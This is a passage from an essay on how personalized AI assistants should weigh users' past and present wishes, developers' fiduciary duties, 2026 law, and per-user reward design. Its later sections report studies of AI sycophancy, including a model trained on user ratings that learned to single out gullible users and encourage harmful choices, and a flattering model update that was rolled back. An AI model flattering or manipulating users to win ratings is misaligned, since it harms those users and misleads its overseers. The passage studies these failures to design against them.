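Quoting what she said in January raises the question of which version of her an assistant should obey, which Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "drop anchor" by holding to the values the user started with, but this would trap her in opinions she has outgrown. It can also "chase the horizon" by following whatever she values now, which would treat every lapse as a change in her values.

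Under the Model Spec, a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level of authority if the two conflict or the later one makes the earlier one irrelevant, though the model should assume that earlier context still matters when that is plausible. This works well for most conflicts. If a user told her assistant in March to enforce a strict diet and asks in July for a cake recipe, the assistant might mention the diet once and then give her the recipe.

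The rule that a later message overrides an earlier one works badly when the user wrote the earlier one in anticipation of the later request. A man with bipolar disorder might write while well: "If I stop sleeping and start planning big purchases, remind me to call my brother and don't help me buy anything until I have." Months later, awake for the third night, he tells the assistant to forget all that and find him a boat to buy. If the assistant follows the later message, his earlier instruction fails in the situation he wrote it for.

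Some earlier wishes have more force in medicine. According to *Eating and drinking interventions for people at risk of lacking decision-making capacity*, doctors in England and Wales must follow a valid advance decision to refuse treatment if it applies to the situation, even if the patient may die. The decision takes effect only once the patient lacks capacity, and she can withdraw it at any time while she has capacity. She can use it only to refuse treatment, not to demand it.

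The same conditions suit an assistant. The man's instruction should name the signs that activate it and what the assistant should then do. He can cancel it in a sentence unless those signs are present, in which case the assistant should follow it for a limited time and tell him that it is doing so. Because he chose the restriction, the assistant needs less evidence of impairment to enforce it than to enforce one the developer imposed. He could also bind himself more firmly, as problem gamblers in Britain do when they join a national self-exclusion scheme that they can't leave before a set period ends.

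An ill person's present wishes still carry some weight. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B*, which Reed-Berendt and Ganguli-Mitra discuss, a judge found that amputating a man's leg against his wishes would not be in his best interests, even though he lacked capacity to make the decision. The judge said it would be wrong to automatically discount the views of people with a mental disability. So the assistant should still ask the user why he wants the boat, since he may have wanted one for years.

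### Mistaking disagreement for incapacity

The greatest danger is that assistants will come to judge users impaired simply for rejecting advice. Some clinicians already do this with patients, despite a statute that requires them to avoid it. According to *End-of-life decision-making capacity in an elderly patient with schizophrenia and terminal cancer*, clinicians may presume that a patient has capacity if she is willing to accept the treatment they propose. They then scrutinize the patients who refuse and miss those who agree without understanding. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* found that fewer than 15% of the assessments it reviewed reported the proper legal criteria, and most used arbitrary criteria or none.

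Reed-Berendt and Ganguli-Mitra (2025), in *The relationship between capacity and credibility*, argue that an assessor also has to decide whether to believe the person, and that prejudice can affect that decision. They describe Anna, a 46-year-old with diabetes and a mild learning disability, who wanted to leave a care home and wrote her own plan for living independently. A psychiatrist considered her too rigid and self-centered to weigh information, partly because she wouldn't accept that she had mental health needs. In disputes about anorexia, they report, no court has ever found that a woman had capacity to make decisions about her nutrition, however carefully she argued. Some of these findings may have been right, since anorexia does affect how people think about food. But since no woman in these disputes has been found to have capacity, courts may be treating the diagnosis itself as proof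 of incapacity.

A personalized assistant could easily mistake a diagnosis for evidence of impaired judgment, because its memory may contain one. A user who once mentioned bipolar disorder shouldn't have her judgment tested whenever she is cheerful. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person's condition, age or appearance isn't enough to establish incapacity, and developers should forbid their assistants to treat a diagnosis alone as a warning sign. They should also have the assistant check the user's understanding whenever the stakes are high, even if the user agrees with everything. Someone who agrees to a complicated pension transfer may need that check more than someone who argues.

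The user should also be able to dispute the assistant's judgment, which is difficult if she doesn't know about it. But a man who believes that newscasters are watching him may take news of a "risk flag" as confirmation. The assistant can instead cite something he said, which he can answer directly: "You told me you've been awake for two nights, so I'd like to wait before booking anything." If he replies that he works nights and slept all afternoon, the assistant should believe him and book the ticket unless it has some other reason for concern.

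## Where the comparison with professionals breaks down

The man who says he slept all afternoon may not be telling the truth. A psychiatrist in the same room could see whether he looked exhausted or talked too fast, but an assistant has only his message. An assistant's position differs from a professional's in other ways too. Some of the differences call for a stricter rule, some call for a looser one, and a few remove the reason for a professional rule entirely.

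### Clients an assistant can't see

A pharmacist can phone the doctor who wrote an odd prescription, but an assistant told "I'm a nurse" has no one to call to check the claim. If a false claim would endanger only the person making it, the assistant can usually accept it. It should give the claim much less weight when the answer could help someone hurt others, because a person planning a poisoning would say the same thing. Memory makes the problem worse. A single lie can stay in a user's profile and affect answers for years, so a stored job title shouldn't be enough for the assistant to provide dangerous information.

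The person typing may also not be the person in the profile. If a father lends his phone to his 12-year-old daughter and she asks how many painkillers she can take, a dose meant for him could harm her. An assistant therefore has a stricter duty than a professional to check that its advice fits the person, and it should confirm whom the answer is for when a mistake would be serious. It has less of a duty to notice problems, because it can't be blamed for missing signs it never saw, such as a rash.

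### No license and no settled standard of care

Professionals get some latitude because other people check how they use it. A doctor's regulator can take away her license, and a court can ask other doctors whether her decision was reasonable. AI assistants have no license that a regulator could take away. Professional rules that leave a decision to the practitioner's judgment therefore lose most of their justification when an AI assistant makes the decision.

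Even the duties that could carry over are vague. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) says that the broad duties of loyalty and care become workable through narrower duties specific to each field. For example, investment advisers must get the best execution of a client's instructions, and doctors must obtain informed consent. For AI assistants, the paper can list only suggestions from the academic literature, such as making the system's objectives transparent. Until firmer duties exist, developers have to write their own standards, and outsiders can hold a developer to its standards only if those standards are public.

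### Every subject at once

A user going through a divorce might ask in one message whether she can keep the house, what will happen to her pension and whether it is normal to feel this bad. A lawyer, a financial adviser and a doctor would each answer one part, under different rules. Lawyers ordinarily wait for a client to ask before giving advice, whereas doctors must volunteer material risks.

An assistant can apply each field's rules to the part of the answer that belongs to that field. Applying the strictest profession's rules to the whole answer would be simpler, but the assistant would then need a user's full financial history before it could offer sympathy about her divorce. Because it works across fields, the assistant also has a duty that specialists rarely have. If she plans to sell shares to buy out her husband's half of the house, her divorce lawyer may not know that she bought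 them 20 years ago for a tenth of their present price. If the assistant knows, it should mention the tax bill.

### One rule for millions of people

Suppose a million people need the same kind of advice and each has a 1% chance of getting a wrong answer. If independent advisers answer them, about 10,000 people get bad advice, and the number will rarely differ from that by more than a few hundred. If one assistant applies one rule to everybody, and there is a 1% chance that the rule is wrong, the expected number is still 10,000. The actual number, however, is either zero or a million. With $N$ people and an error rate of $p$, the standard deviations are

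$$\sqrt{Np(1-p)} \approx 100 \quad \text{(independent advisers)}, \qquad N\sqrt{p(1-p)} \approx 100{,}000 \quad \text{(one shared rule)}$$

Real assistants fall somewhere between these extremes, but a developer still has to test a rule much more thoroughly than a single doctor tests a hunch. On the other hand, the developer can correct the rule for every user within days, while a profession can take years to abandon a bad treatment.

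Personalization loses part of that advantage because when each user's score goes wrong in a different way, no single failure is large enough to attract attention. Joshi (2024) points out in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?* that even marginal effects of an agreeable assistant could add up across many users.

### Easy to leave, until it knows you

A patient whose doctor refuses a request may wait weeks to see another, which is why doctors have less freedom to refuse when alternatives are scarce. A user can ask another assistant the same question in seconds, so an assistant's refusal usually harms her less, and the assistant has less of a duty to arrange an alternative. But an assistant can't refer her to a colleague with independent judgment. A second model may have learned from similar text and ratings, so its agreement is weaker evidence than a second doctor's. Someone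 who wants reassurance can also keep switching assistants until she gets it.

Leaving an assistant becomes harder as it learns more about the user. After two years, switching would mean explaining her health, family and work all over again. That history strengthens the assistant's duties to keep her information confidential and to tell her what matters in her case, because it can hardly claim to lack the relevant facts. But sharing this history with an assistant doesn't give her the legal protection that a lawyer's clients have. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover documents a defendant had created with Claude while preparing his defense.

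Assistants also mostly provide information rather than treatment or representation, so the rules on refusing are less strict for them. This difference is shrinking as assistants start to book, buy and send things for their users.

### The developer as the fiduciary

A lawyer can't represent both sides of a contested divorce, but a husband and wife may both ask the same assistant how to win. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users can't sensibly be banned from serving opposing sides. The duty of confidentiality behind that ban can still apply, so nothing one spouse tells the assistant should affect its answers to the other.

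The conflict between the user and the company is harder to resolve. Human professionals face a version of it when they work on commission, and they often recommend what pays them. Benjamin Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the conflict goes deeper with assistants. A client or regulator can examine an adviser's commission separately from her advice, but a commercial assistant may have learned to give its advice by optimizing the measure that earns the company money.

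Lange concludes that the developer owes the user fiduciary duties. The developer controls the assistant's training, memory and personality, the user can't inspect any of it, and she comes to rely on it over months. These facts alone don't make someone a fiduciary, since employers have similar power over employees. On Lange's account, the deciding fact is an undertaking to act in the other person's interest, which the developer makes by designing an assistant that presents itself as attentive and concerned for her. A general-purpose assistant that someone uses for months, with custom instructions and a memory, meets the test. Four duties follow:

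| Duty | What the developer must do | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Use its control over the assistant in the user's interest | Training the assistant to agree because agreement keeps people subscribed |
| Care | Look for harms that build up too slowly for a user to notice | Never checking whether months of validation distort users' judgment |
| Candor | Disclose material facts at the start and when the system changes | Replacing the assistant's personality without notice |
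| Good faith | Use its authority for purposes the user could reasonably expect | Redesigning the assistant around the developer's own idea of a good life |

A developer can breach its duty of loyalty to users without harming anyone. A trustee who puts the trust's money into a business she profits from has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a decision unaffected by the trustee's own interests. Similarly, evidence that users are happy doesn't show that a company was loyal to them if it tuned its assistant for retention.

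Lange borrows a three-step remedy from fiduciary law. The developer must eliminate the conflict if it can. Otherwise, it must neutralize the conflict, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide how the assistant behaves, and by having outsiders review the training. If neither is possible, it must stop the conflicted activity. Applied strictly, the last step could rule out many commercial assistants unless engineers learn to separate engagement from the training target, which Lange says is difficult with current methods.

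The duty of good faith makes it harder to justify limiting deference. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant push back more often, purely because the developer thinks this is better for users. It announces and explains the change, and expects to lose business. Lange still counts this as a breach, because users never authorized the developer to decide how they should use the assistant. Requirements such as legal compliance and the protection of third parties are exempt.

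On this view, a developer that suddenly overrode people's requests for fewer warnings would need a strong justification and should consider letting them choose. But the objection doesn't justify false reassurance. Lange also argues that flattery is itself a breach of candor, and that a warning at sign-up doesn't remedy it because people forget the warning or assume the current conversation is an exception. A developer that stops its assistant from calling the woman's plan safe is therefore meeting a duty it already had.

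An earlier proposal put the duty on the software. Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, tested whether models could recognize fiduciary obligations in situations drawn from American court opinions. OpenAI's then-newest model was right 78% of the time, compared with 27% for one from 2020. Today's models would presumably do better, but a company could still train a model to sell, even if the model can recognize disloyalty. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty* that software also has no money to pay a wronged user. A court would therefore have nobody to enforce the duty against.

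### Duties that come from acting like an adviser

Erickson (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, which argues that a company takes on an adviser's responsibilities if it designs an assistant to behave like a human adviser. The assistant should protect the user's privacy, disclose conflicts of interest, and put her interests ahead of the company's desire for engagement. For example, an assistant whose owner has taken money from payday lenders should say so when someone asks about small-business loans.

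An assistant's manner is a weak basis for the duty. A company might avoid the duty by making its assistant sound mechanical, yet Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that a cooler tone doesn't make flattery safe. Lange's account is stronger here because it also relies on the developer's control and the user's dependence, which remain however the assistant sounds.

The first of three objections Erickson answers is that an assistant is a tool, and nobody expects loyalty from a hammer. Erickson replies that hammers don't advise people on every part of their lives, and that the duty can fall on the company anyway. This reply seems right. Another objection is that the duty is impractical. Erickson replies that law firms and medical offices manage it. But they serve far fewer people, usually know whom they are serving, and have detailed professional rules to follow.

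The remaining worry is that a loyal assistant would be overbearing and refuse, for example, to recommend a vape. Erickson thinks the assistant could give the information with a warning, and suggests considering how severe and likely the harm is and whether it affects anyone else, but this leaves the difficult cases open. Loyalty means putting the user's interests before the company's. It doesn't settle what to do when the user's interests and wishes differ, so it can't replace the earlier rules on disclosure, fit and insistence.

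### Information fiduciaries and their critics

These proposals derive mainly from *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) by the legal scholar Jack Balkin. Balkin argued that companies such as Google and Facebook resemble doctors and lawyers because people have to trust them with sensitive information and can't see how they use it. He reasoned that the law already restricts what doctors do with patients' secrets, and does so without violating doctors' freedom of speech, so it could impose similar but lighter duties on online companies. He didn't think these duties would forbid advertising. In *AI Loyalty* (2020), Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues extended the concern to assistants such as Alexa and Siri, starting from the loyalty people expect of doctors, lawyers and financial advisers.

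Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Directors of American companies already owe duties to shareholders, and a company that makes its money by watching users and selling their attention can't serve both groups faithfully. A doctor may have occasional conflicts of interest, but such a company's conflict is part of its basic business. Khan and Pozen also doubted that courts could enforce a vague duty across millions of users. They feared that the flattering word "fiduciary" would reduce the pressure on lawmakers to break up dominant companies or ban harmful business models.

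Balkin replied in 2020 that directors have no duty to break the law for shareholders' benefit, so a legal duty to users would take priority over profit. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that businesses in health care and finance already balance duties to patients or clients against duties to shareholders. In response, Lange limits the claim to assistants people use over a long period and presents it as a complement to competition policy.

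These replies deal with the formal conflict better than the practical one. A law can rank users above shareholders, but a company will still test the law's limits if disloyalty is profitable and hard to detect. Khan and Pozen's argument is strongest against an assistant funded by advertising and weaker against one funded by subscriptions. But a subscription business still wants people to renew, and Lange notes that training on human ratings produces sycophancy whatever the revenue model.

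### Engagement and advertising

Some of the measures that companies optimize conflict with loyalty to users more than others. Lange sees no conflict in optimizing a signal that tracks whether the user benefits. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect guide to benefit, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal when the company knows the ratings are misleading but doesn't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Optimizing for retention or revenue conflicts with loyalty directly.

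Shopping agents illustrate the problem. In April 2025 Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", an agent that buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. In May 2026 Amazon made it part of Alexa for Shopping, which draws on a person's whole shopping history. Genasci Smith and colleagues observe that Amazon doesn't tell people how the agent weighs its own products against alternatives. The paper identifies an incentive for Amazon to steer people but doesn't show that it has done so. A shopper would have trouble finding out whether it has.

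In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for US users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said that it would label the ads and keep them separate from answers, that they would not influence what ChatGPT says, and that it does not optimize for time spent in the product. Keeping these promises would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. But a company that earns more when people stay longer still has a reason to favor whatever makes them stay, and outsiders can't easily check what it optimizes for.

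Disclosure helps less than it would with a human adviser. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that it works only if people have the time and skill to judge what they learn, and have alternatives. Someone using an agent may never see the options it passed over. A system can even learn to undermine disclosure. Benthall and Shekman point out that one trained to maximize clicks on advertisements can learn to present choices in ways that obtain uninformed consent. So Genasci Smith and colleagues want developers both to disclose commercial ties and to refrain from steering users toward commercial partners against the users' interests. They would limit this duty to agents acting with a user's authority, and begin with fields such as health and finance.

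### Whether competition can replace loyalty

If users can leave in seconds, companies may have to serve them well even without a duty of loyalty. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this. In its model, several self-interested providers each design an assistant to influence what users do. Each user picks the assistant that is best for her, talks to it and then acts.

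Let $a_i$ be what user $i$ does, $y$ the true state of the world, and $F_{j,i}(a_i,y)$ how much provider $j$ likes user $i$'s action in that state. The theorem needs two conditions, with no negative weights:

$$u^P_j \approx c_j + \sum_i \lambda_{j,i}\,F_{j,i}(a_i,y), \qquad u^U_i \approx c_i + \sum_j w_{j,i}\,F_{j,i}(a_i,y)$$

A provider's interest $u^P_j$ is the sum of its separate stakes in each user. A user's interest $u^U_i$ is a weighted sum of the providers' stakes in her. For example, a user might want both to avoid losses and to earn high returns, while one provider gains only when she avoids losses and another only when she earns high returns. Neither provider shares both interests, but together the two providers cover them.

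Let $B_i$ be the benefit she would get from a perfectly loyal assistant that knew only what all these providers know. In any equilibrium, where no provider can gain by changing its own assistant, her expected benefit is at least

$$B_i - 2\varepsilon_U - 2\varepsilon_P\,\mu_i$$

where $\varepsilon_U$ and $\varepsilon_P$ are the largest errors in the two approximations and $\mu_i$ adds up the ratios $w_{j,i}/\lambda_{j,i}$. If the conditions hold exactly, she does at least as well as with the loyal assistant. To see why, suppose she were doing worse. Any of the providers could offer her the loyal assistant, and she would switch to it. Because her interest is a weighted sum of their stakes in her, her gain would have to raise at least one provider's stake. That provider would profit by making the offer, so the market couldn't have been in equilibrium.

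This argument depends on personalization, because a provider must be able to improve one user's assistant without changing anyone else's. Collina and colleagues illustrate this with two providers and two users. Suppose each provider gets 1/4 if its favorite user learns the truth and acts on it, and 3/4 if the other user stays uninformed. With a single assistant for everybody, a provider gets 1/4 for telling the truth and 3/4 for saying nothing, so both can settle on saying nothing. With separate assistants, each provider can gain by telling its favorite user the truth.

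This is a serious argument for personalization, but its assumptions leave out most of what makes flattery a problem. Users in the model know how likely different states of the world are, interpret every answer correctly and choose the assistant that serves them best, whereas real people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering answers higher. Users' preferences in the model also stay fixed, so no assistant can change what they want. Finally, the providers' interests have to differ in a way that lets a weighted sum of them reflect the user's interests. If every provider gains when users talk for longer, no weighted sum will include a user's interest in logging off.

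Collina and colleagues tested the conditions on survey data, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Weighted mixtures of several models' answers matched each group's opinions better than any single model did, and the match improved as they added models. However, they scored an answer by how many people in a group would choose it, and the models weren't competing for users. The test shows that a varied set of models can cover a range of opinions, but not that a weighted mix of companies' profits would match users' interests.

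### The law in late 2026

American law doesn't impose a general duty of loyalty on the developers of assistants. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the law treats software as a tool of the person using it, and because the user doesn't directly control what the developer does, courts are unlikely to find that the developer is the user's agent. Creating a duty of loyalty would require new legislation or regulation. Consumer Reports' *Defining 'Loyalty' for AI Agents* describes a range of possible relationships, from fiduciary to mere technology provider, and most developers would prefer to be near the technology provider end.

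Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is the most direct attempt to change this. Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, and it was pending before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It would let people send AI agents of their choice onto large online platforms and require the agents' providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission. The firm expects the bill's duties to strain businesses that depend on advertising and to push providers towards subscriptions or flat fees.

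Senator Mark Warner's office published a draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* in June that spells out the duties. An agent may not benefit itself to the user's detriment or use her data for advertising or behavioral profiling. It must keep real-time records of what it does for her and show them to her when she asks. She can't waive any of these duties, even by consenting.

That draft would cause difficulties for an insistent client, because it forbids an agent both to manage a user's accounts in a way that causes reasonably foreseeable harm and to go against her directions. If the woman understands the risk and tells an agent to put $240,000 into one stock, it might breach one duty by obeying and the other by refusing. She couldn't resolve this by insisting, because the duties can't be waived. A workable law would need to let capable adults accept risks to themselves but not let them waive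 the company's duty of loyalty.

States have regulated particular uses. In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. A California law in force since January 2026 bars AI systems from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed professional. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closest to a loyalty rule, because it restricts choosing which products to advertise to someone based on what they tell the chatbot.

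Some states have laws specifically for companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. New York requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they aren't talking to a human. California has similar rules, with extra protections for children, and lets injured users sue. An early version of the California bill would also have restricted rewards designed to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that part before the bill passed. Colorado, which passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024, also scaled back, replacing it with a narrower law in May 2026 before the original took effect.

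The remaining tool is the ordinary law against deceiving consumers. The FTC acted in 2024 against DoNotPay, which had exaggerated the abilities of its "AI lawyer". Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the industry. Even if the states win, the suits may do little about loyalty, because a company can describe its product honestly and still favor its own interests.

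### When information becomes regulated advice

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule called "Provide information without giving regulated advice". Under this rule, the assistant should inform people about legal, medical and financial matters, offer some direction where it can, and suggest professional help where appropriate. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rule at developer level, which means businesses can change it, so a licensed broker could have its assistant go further. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies separately forbid customers to use its services for tailored advice that requires a license unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

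The word "tailored" matters because personalization may itself turn information into advice. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the US Supreme Court let a man keep publishing investment newsletters after regulators had revoked his firm's registration as an adviser. The Court reasoned that the newsletters gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice, and said a person-to-person relationship would be different. When an assistant knows the woman's savings, age and plans, what it tells her looks much less impersonal than a newsletter.

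The rule fits the earlier principle that an assistant should give general or conditional answers when it doesn't know enough to recommend something. But it wouldn't justify being vague. An assistant can show the woman what she would have left after a 50% fall, whether or not anyone calls that advice. If it refuses, people who can't afford an adviser lose the most.

### Keeping the provider's gain out

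The fiduciary theories support a candidate principle that the user term should exclude the provider's gain, so a user's value to the company shouldn't raise or lower the score of any answer she sees. Suppose two funds would suit her equally well, except that one costs her $300 more a year and pays the company $50 for the referral. Her term may reflect her taste for simple products or her dislike of tobacco companies, but not the referral payment.

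The shared reward shouldn't include the $50 either, but the user term $d_u$ needs special protection. A slant there is harder for an auditor to find than one in the shared reward, and it could appear only for people who have shown they are easy to persuade.

The gain can also enter $d_u$ unintentionally. If a developer fits $d_u$ to conversation length or renewals, the term will favor whatever keeps this user talking or paying. A renewal is evidence that the assistant helps the user, but people also renew out of habit or loneliness, or because moving two years of history is a lot of trouble. A developer can use renewals to set prices and plan products, and learn whether the assistant helped by asking users later how its advice turned out.

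This principle allows companies to make a profit, and even to show advertisements next to an answer, as long as neither the advertisement nor the hope of showing another affects the answer. Some free services may earn less as a result. A company that can't afford to offer one on those terms should openly reduce the service rather than slant the advice.

### Letting users see and undo what the assistant has learned

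The other candidate principle is that users should be able to see and reverse what an assistant has learned about them. Trustees similarly have to account to their beneficiaries for what they have done, and patients can usually read their medical records. The principle matters more for an assistant than for a doctor, because a doctor's habits don't change each time a patient shows displeasure. Lange adds that users should get advance notice of material changes and keep their history in a form they can take elsewhere. A portable history would also make competition more effective, since people could switch assistants without starting again.

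The woman could use a sentence like "You get fewer warnings about investments because you rated 14 of them down", along with a way to undo the change. Access to the raw data isn't enough, because a list of numerical weights would mean nothing to her. Deleting a memory must also remove its effect on her score, or the assistant will keep applying a preference that no longer appears in her settings.

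Users' control over what an assistant records about them has to have exceptions. Someone who has threatened a former partner shouldn't be able to erase the record of it, and a full explanation of how a company detects fraud would help people commit it. A readable profile can also endanger a user if her abusive husband picks up her phone, so an assistant should ask for a password before showing the sensitive parts. Because a developer could misuse any of these exceptions to hide other records, it should tell users what kinds of record it withholds and let someone outside the company check that it withholds nothing else.

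## Building the limits into a per-user reward

A developer who accepts these candidate principles still has to turn them into scores, because training and answer selection both depend on scores. Experience with ratings in AI and medicine suggests that it isn't enough to reward whatever each user rates highly and trust users to mark an assistant down when it misleads them.

### What user ratings reward

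On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model. Within three days the company could see something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer places ahead of every conversation, then spent about a day restoring the previous version of the model.

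OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces GPT‑4o's sycophancy to a combination of changes. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while others involved memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published a few days earlier, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed, so we can't tell from this episode whether ratings alone would have caused the failure. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

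Every ChatGPT user was exposed to the same flattering model, which made the problem fairly easy to notice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a failure that would be much harder to notice. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on ratings from simulated users over several rounds. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few, whose descriptions implied they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in.

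Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to pick them out and encourage them, while it behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. It could earn the highest total rating only by treating the two groups differently. The experiment had no separate score for each user. The model used cues in the text about the person, and Williams and colleagues expect that giving each user a separate model would make the effect worse.

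The simulated users were language models, and the researchers chose settings where they expected problems. They acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic for most people, but the result requires only a small minority of users who reward bad advice.

### How a small bias grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains mathematically how training can turn a slight bias in people's choices into a larger one in a model's answers. Let $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to request $x$ before training on the reward. In the idealized case, its probability afterwards is

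$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common when agreeing answers have a higher average value of $e^{\beta r}$ than correcting ones. If the push is gentle, it is enough to compare the two groups' average rewards. If it is strong, a few flattering answers with very high scores can increase agreement even though corrections score better on average.

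To see how often rewards favor agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Drafting more answers and delivering the highest-scoring one increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest. Optimizing a learned reward can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on the question.

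These findings are compatible with the weak preference for validation that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in human choices. Much of that preference was for agreement with true claims, but a reward model trained on many such choices may still learn to score agreement highly whether or not the claim is true.

Replacing people with an automated judge doesn't necessarily solve this. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against grading instructions that emphasized values they had selected as likely to favor agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher than with instructions that downplayed those values. Values chosen at random had effects in both directions. A developer who adds "be supportive" to a judge's instructions should therefore check what the judge then rewards.

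### Satisfaction scores in medicine

Hospitals and insurers also use patient ratings to judge, and sometimes to pay, doctors. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012) followed 51,946 American adults who had rated their doctors. Compared with the least satisfied quarter, the most satisfied quarter had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission the next year and spent 8.8% more on health care. In the subsample with death records, they had a 26% higher risk of dying over an average of 3.9 years. These figures adjust for age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care.

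The study can't show that pleasing patients raises their risk of death, because nobody randomly assigned patients to satisfying doctors. People who depend on a doctor because they are seriously ill may rate that doctor highly. Fenton and colleagues tested whether illness explained the link by excluding patients who both rated their health as poor and had at least three chronic diseases. The difference in mortality rose to 44%, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation, but patients could still have differed in other ways the study didn't measure.

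Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012), in *Satisfied to Death*, suggested several methodological reasons why the association might be spurious. In a published response quoted in *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, the physician Brenda Sirovich pointed out that the 26% excess in deaths was far larger than the 12% excess in admissions. If extra treatment were causing the excess deaths, one would expect an increase in treatment large enough to explain them.

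Comparisons between hospitals also suggest the opposite. The Center for Health Journalism's *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray?* describes a Harvard study in which hospitals with better patient ratings had fewer deaths and readmissions. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* cites research in which Medicare spent $2,698 less per major operation at highly rated hospitals. These studies are observational too, but they compare hospitals, while Fenton and colleagues compared patients, so the findings could both be correct.

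The 2012 study also measured deference poorly. Four of its five questions asked whether doctors listened, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time, and the fifth asked for an overall rating. None asked whether doctors gave patients what they wanted.

Anthony Jerant and colleagues examined that directly in a study of family doctors published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2018. When doctors denied requests for referrals, pain medication, other new drugs or laboratory tests, patients' satisfaction was roughly 9 to 20 percentile points lower. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Clinician denial of certain patient requests linked with decreased satisfaction*, the study was small, took place at a single center and relied on patients' own reports. It also had no information on whether the requested care was worthwhile, so a low rating after a refusal could mean that the doctor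 was wrong to refuse or that the doctor was right and the patient disliked it.

Training an assistant on user ratings is most like paying doctors according to patient ratings. Fenton and colleagues cite evidence that doctors whose pay depends more on patient satisfaction are more likely to order discretionary services, such as advanced scans for acute back pain. Ratings can be a reasonable way to find out that a doctor is rude or rushed and still be unsafe to maximize.

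### Filtering before the user term applies

The weight of the user term can also be made explicit. If $w$ is the weight a developer gives it, a user's score becomes

$$r_u(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + w\,d_u(x,y)$$

With a sum like this, a large enough user term can outweigh any fault. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) criticize summed rewards in general on the same grounds in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, since a high helpfulness score can hide a serious privacy or safety violation. They argue that some constraints should apply before any trade-off begins. Their pilot tested how current models respond to 91 difficult prompts, so it doesn't show how well such constraints would work.

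The most direct constraint is a filter. Let $f_u$ be the relevant facts about the user's circumstances, and let $A(x,f_u)$ be the set of acceptable answers. The assistant delivers

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y\,\in\,A(x,f_u)} \big[r_0(x,y) + w\,d_u(x,y)\big]$$

A filter discards the unacceptable drafts, and the assistant picks the highest-scoring one that remains. If the filter is right, no amount of negative feedback can bring back a discarded answer.

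The filter needs facts about the user because the same answer can be fine for one person and harmful for another. *SafeCRS* (2026), a paper on conversational recommender systems, criticizes safety training that applies the same limits to everyone. For example, a horror film may be a bad suggestion for someone with a history of trauma. The paper proposes training constraints that depend on the user. But the filter should have no access to the user's ratings, or she could gradually train it to let flattery through.

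Filters can fail by accepting bad answers or rejecting good ones. They may also reject every draft, so the developer has to decide what the assistant should do in that case. It could draft again, ask a question or openly decline part of the request. It shouldn't deliver the least bad draft, because the filter rejected that one too.

### Capping the user term

A cap needs no judgment about the content of an answer. It limits the user term to between $-c$ and $+c$:

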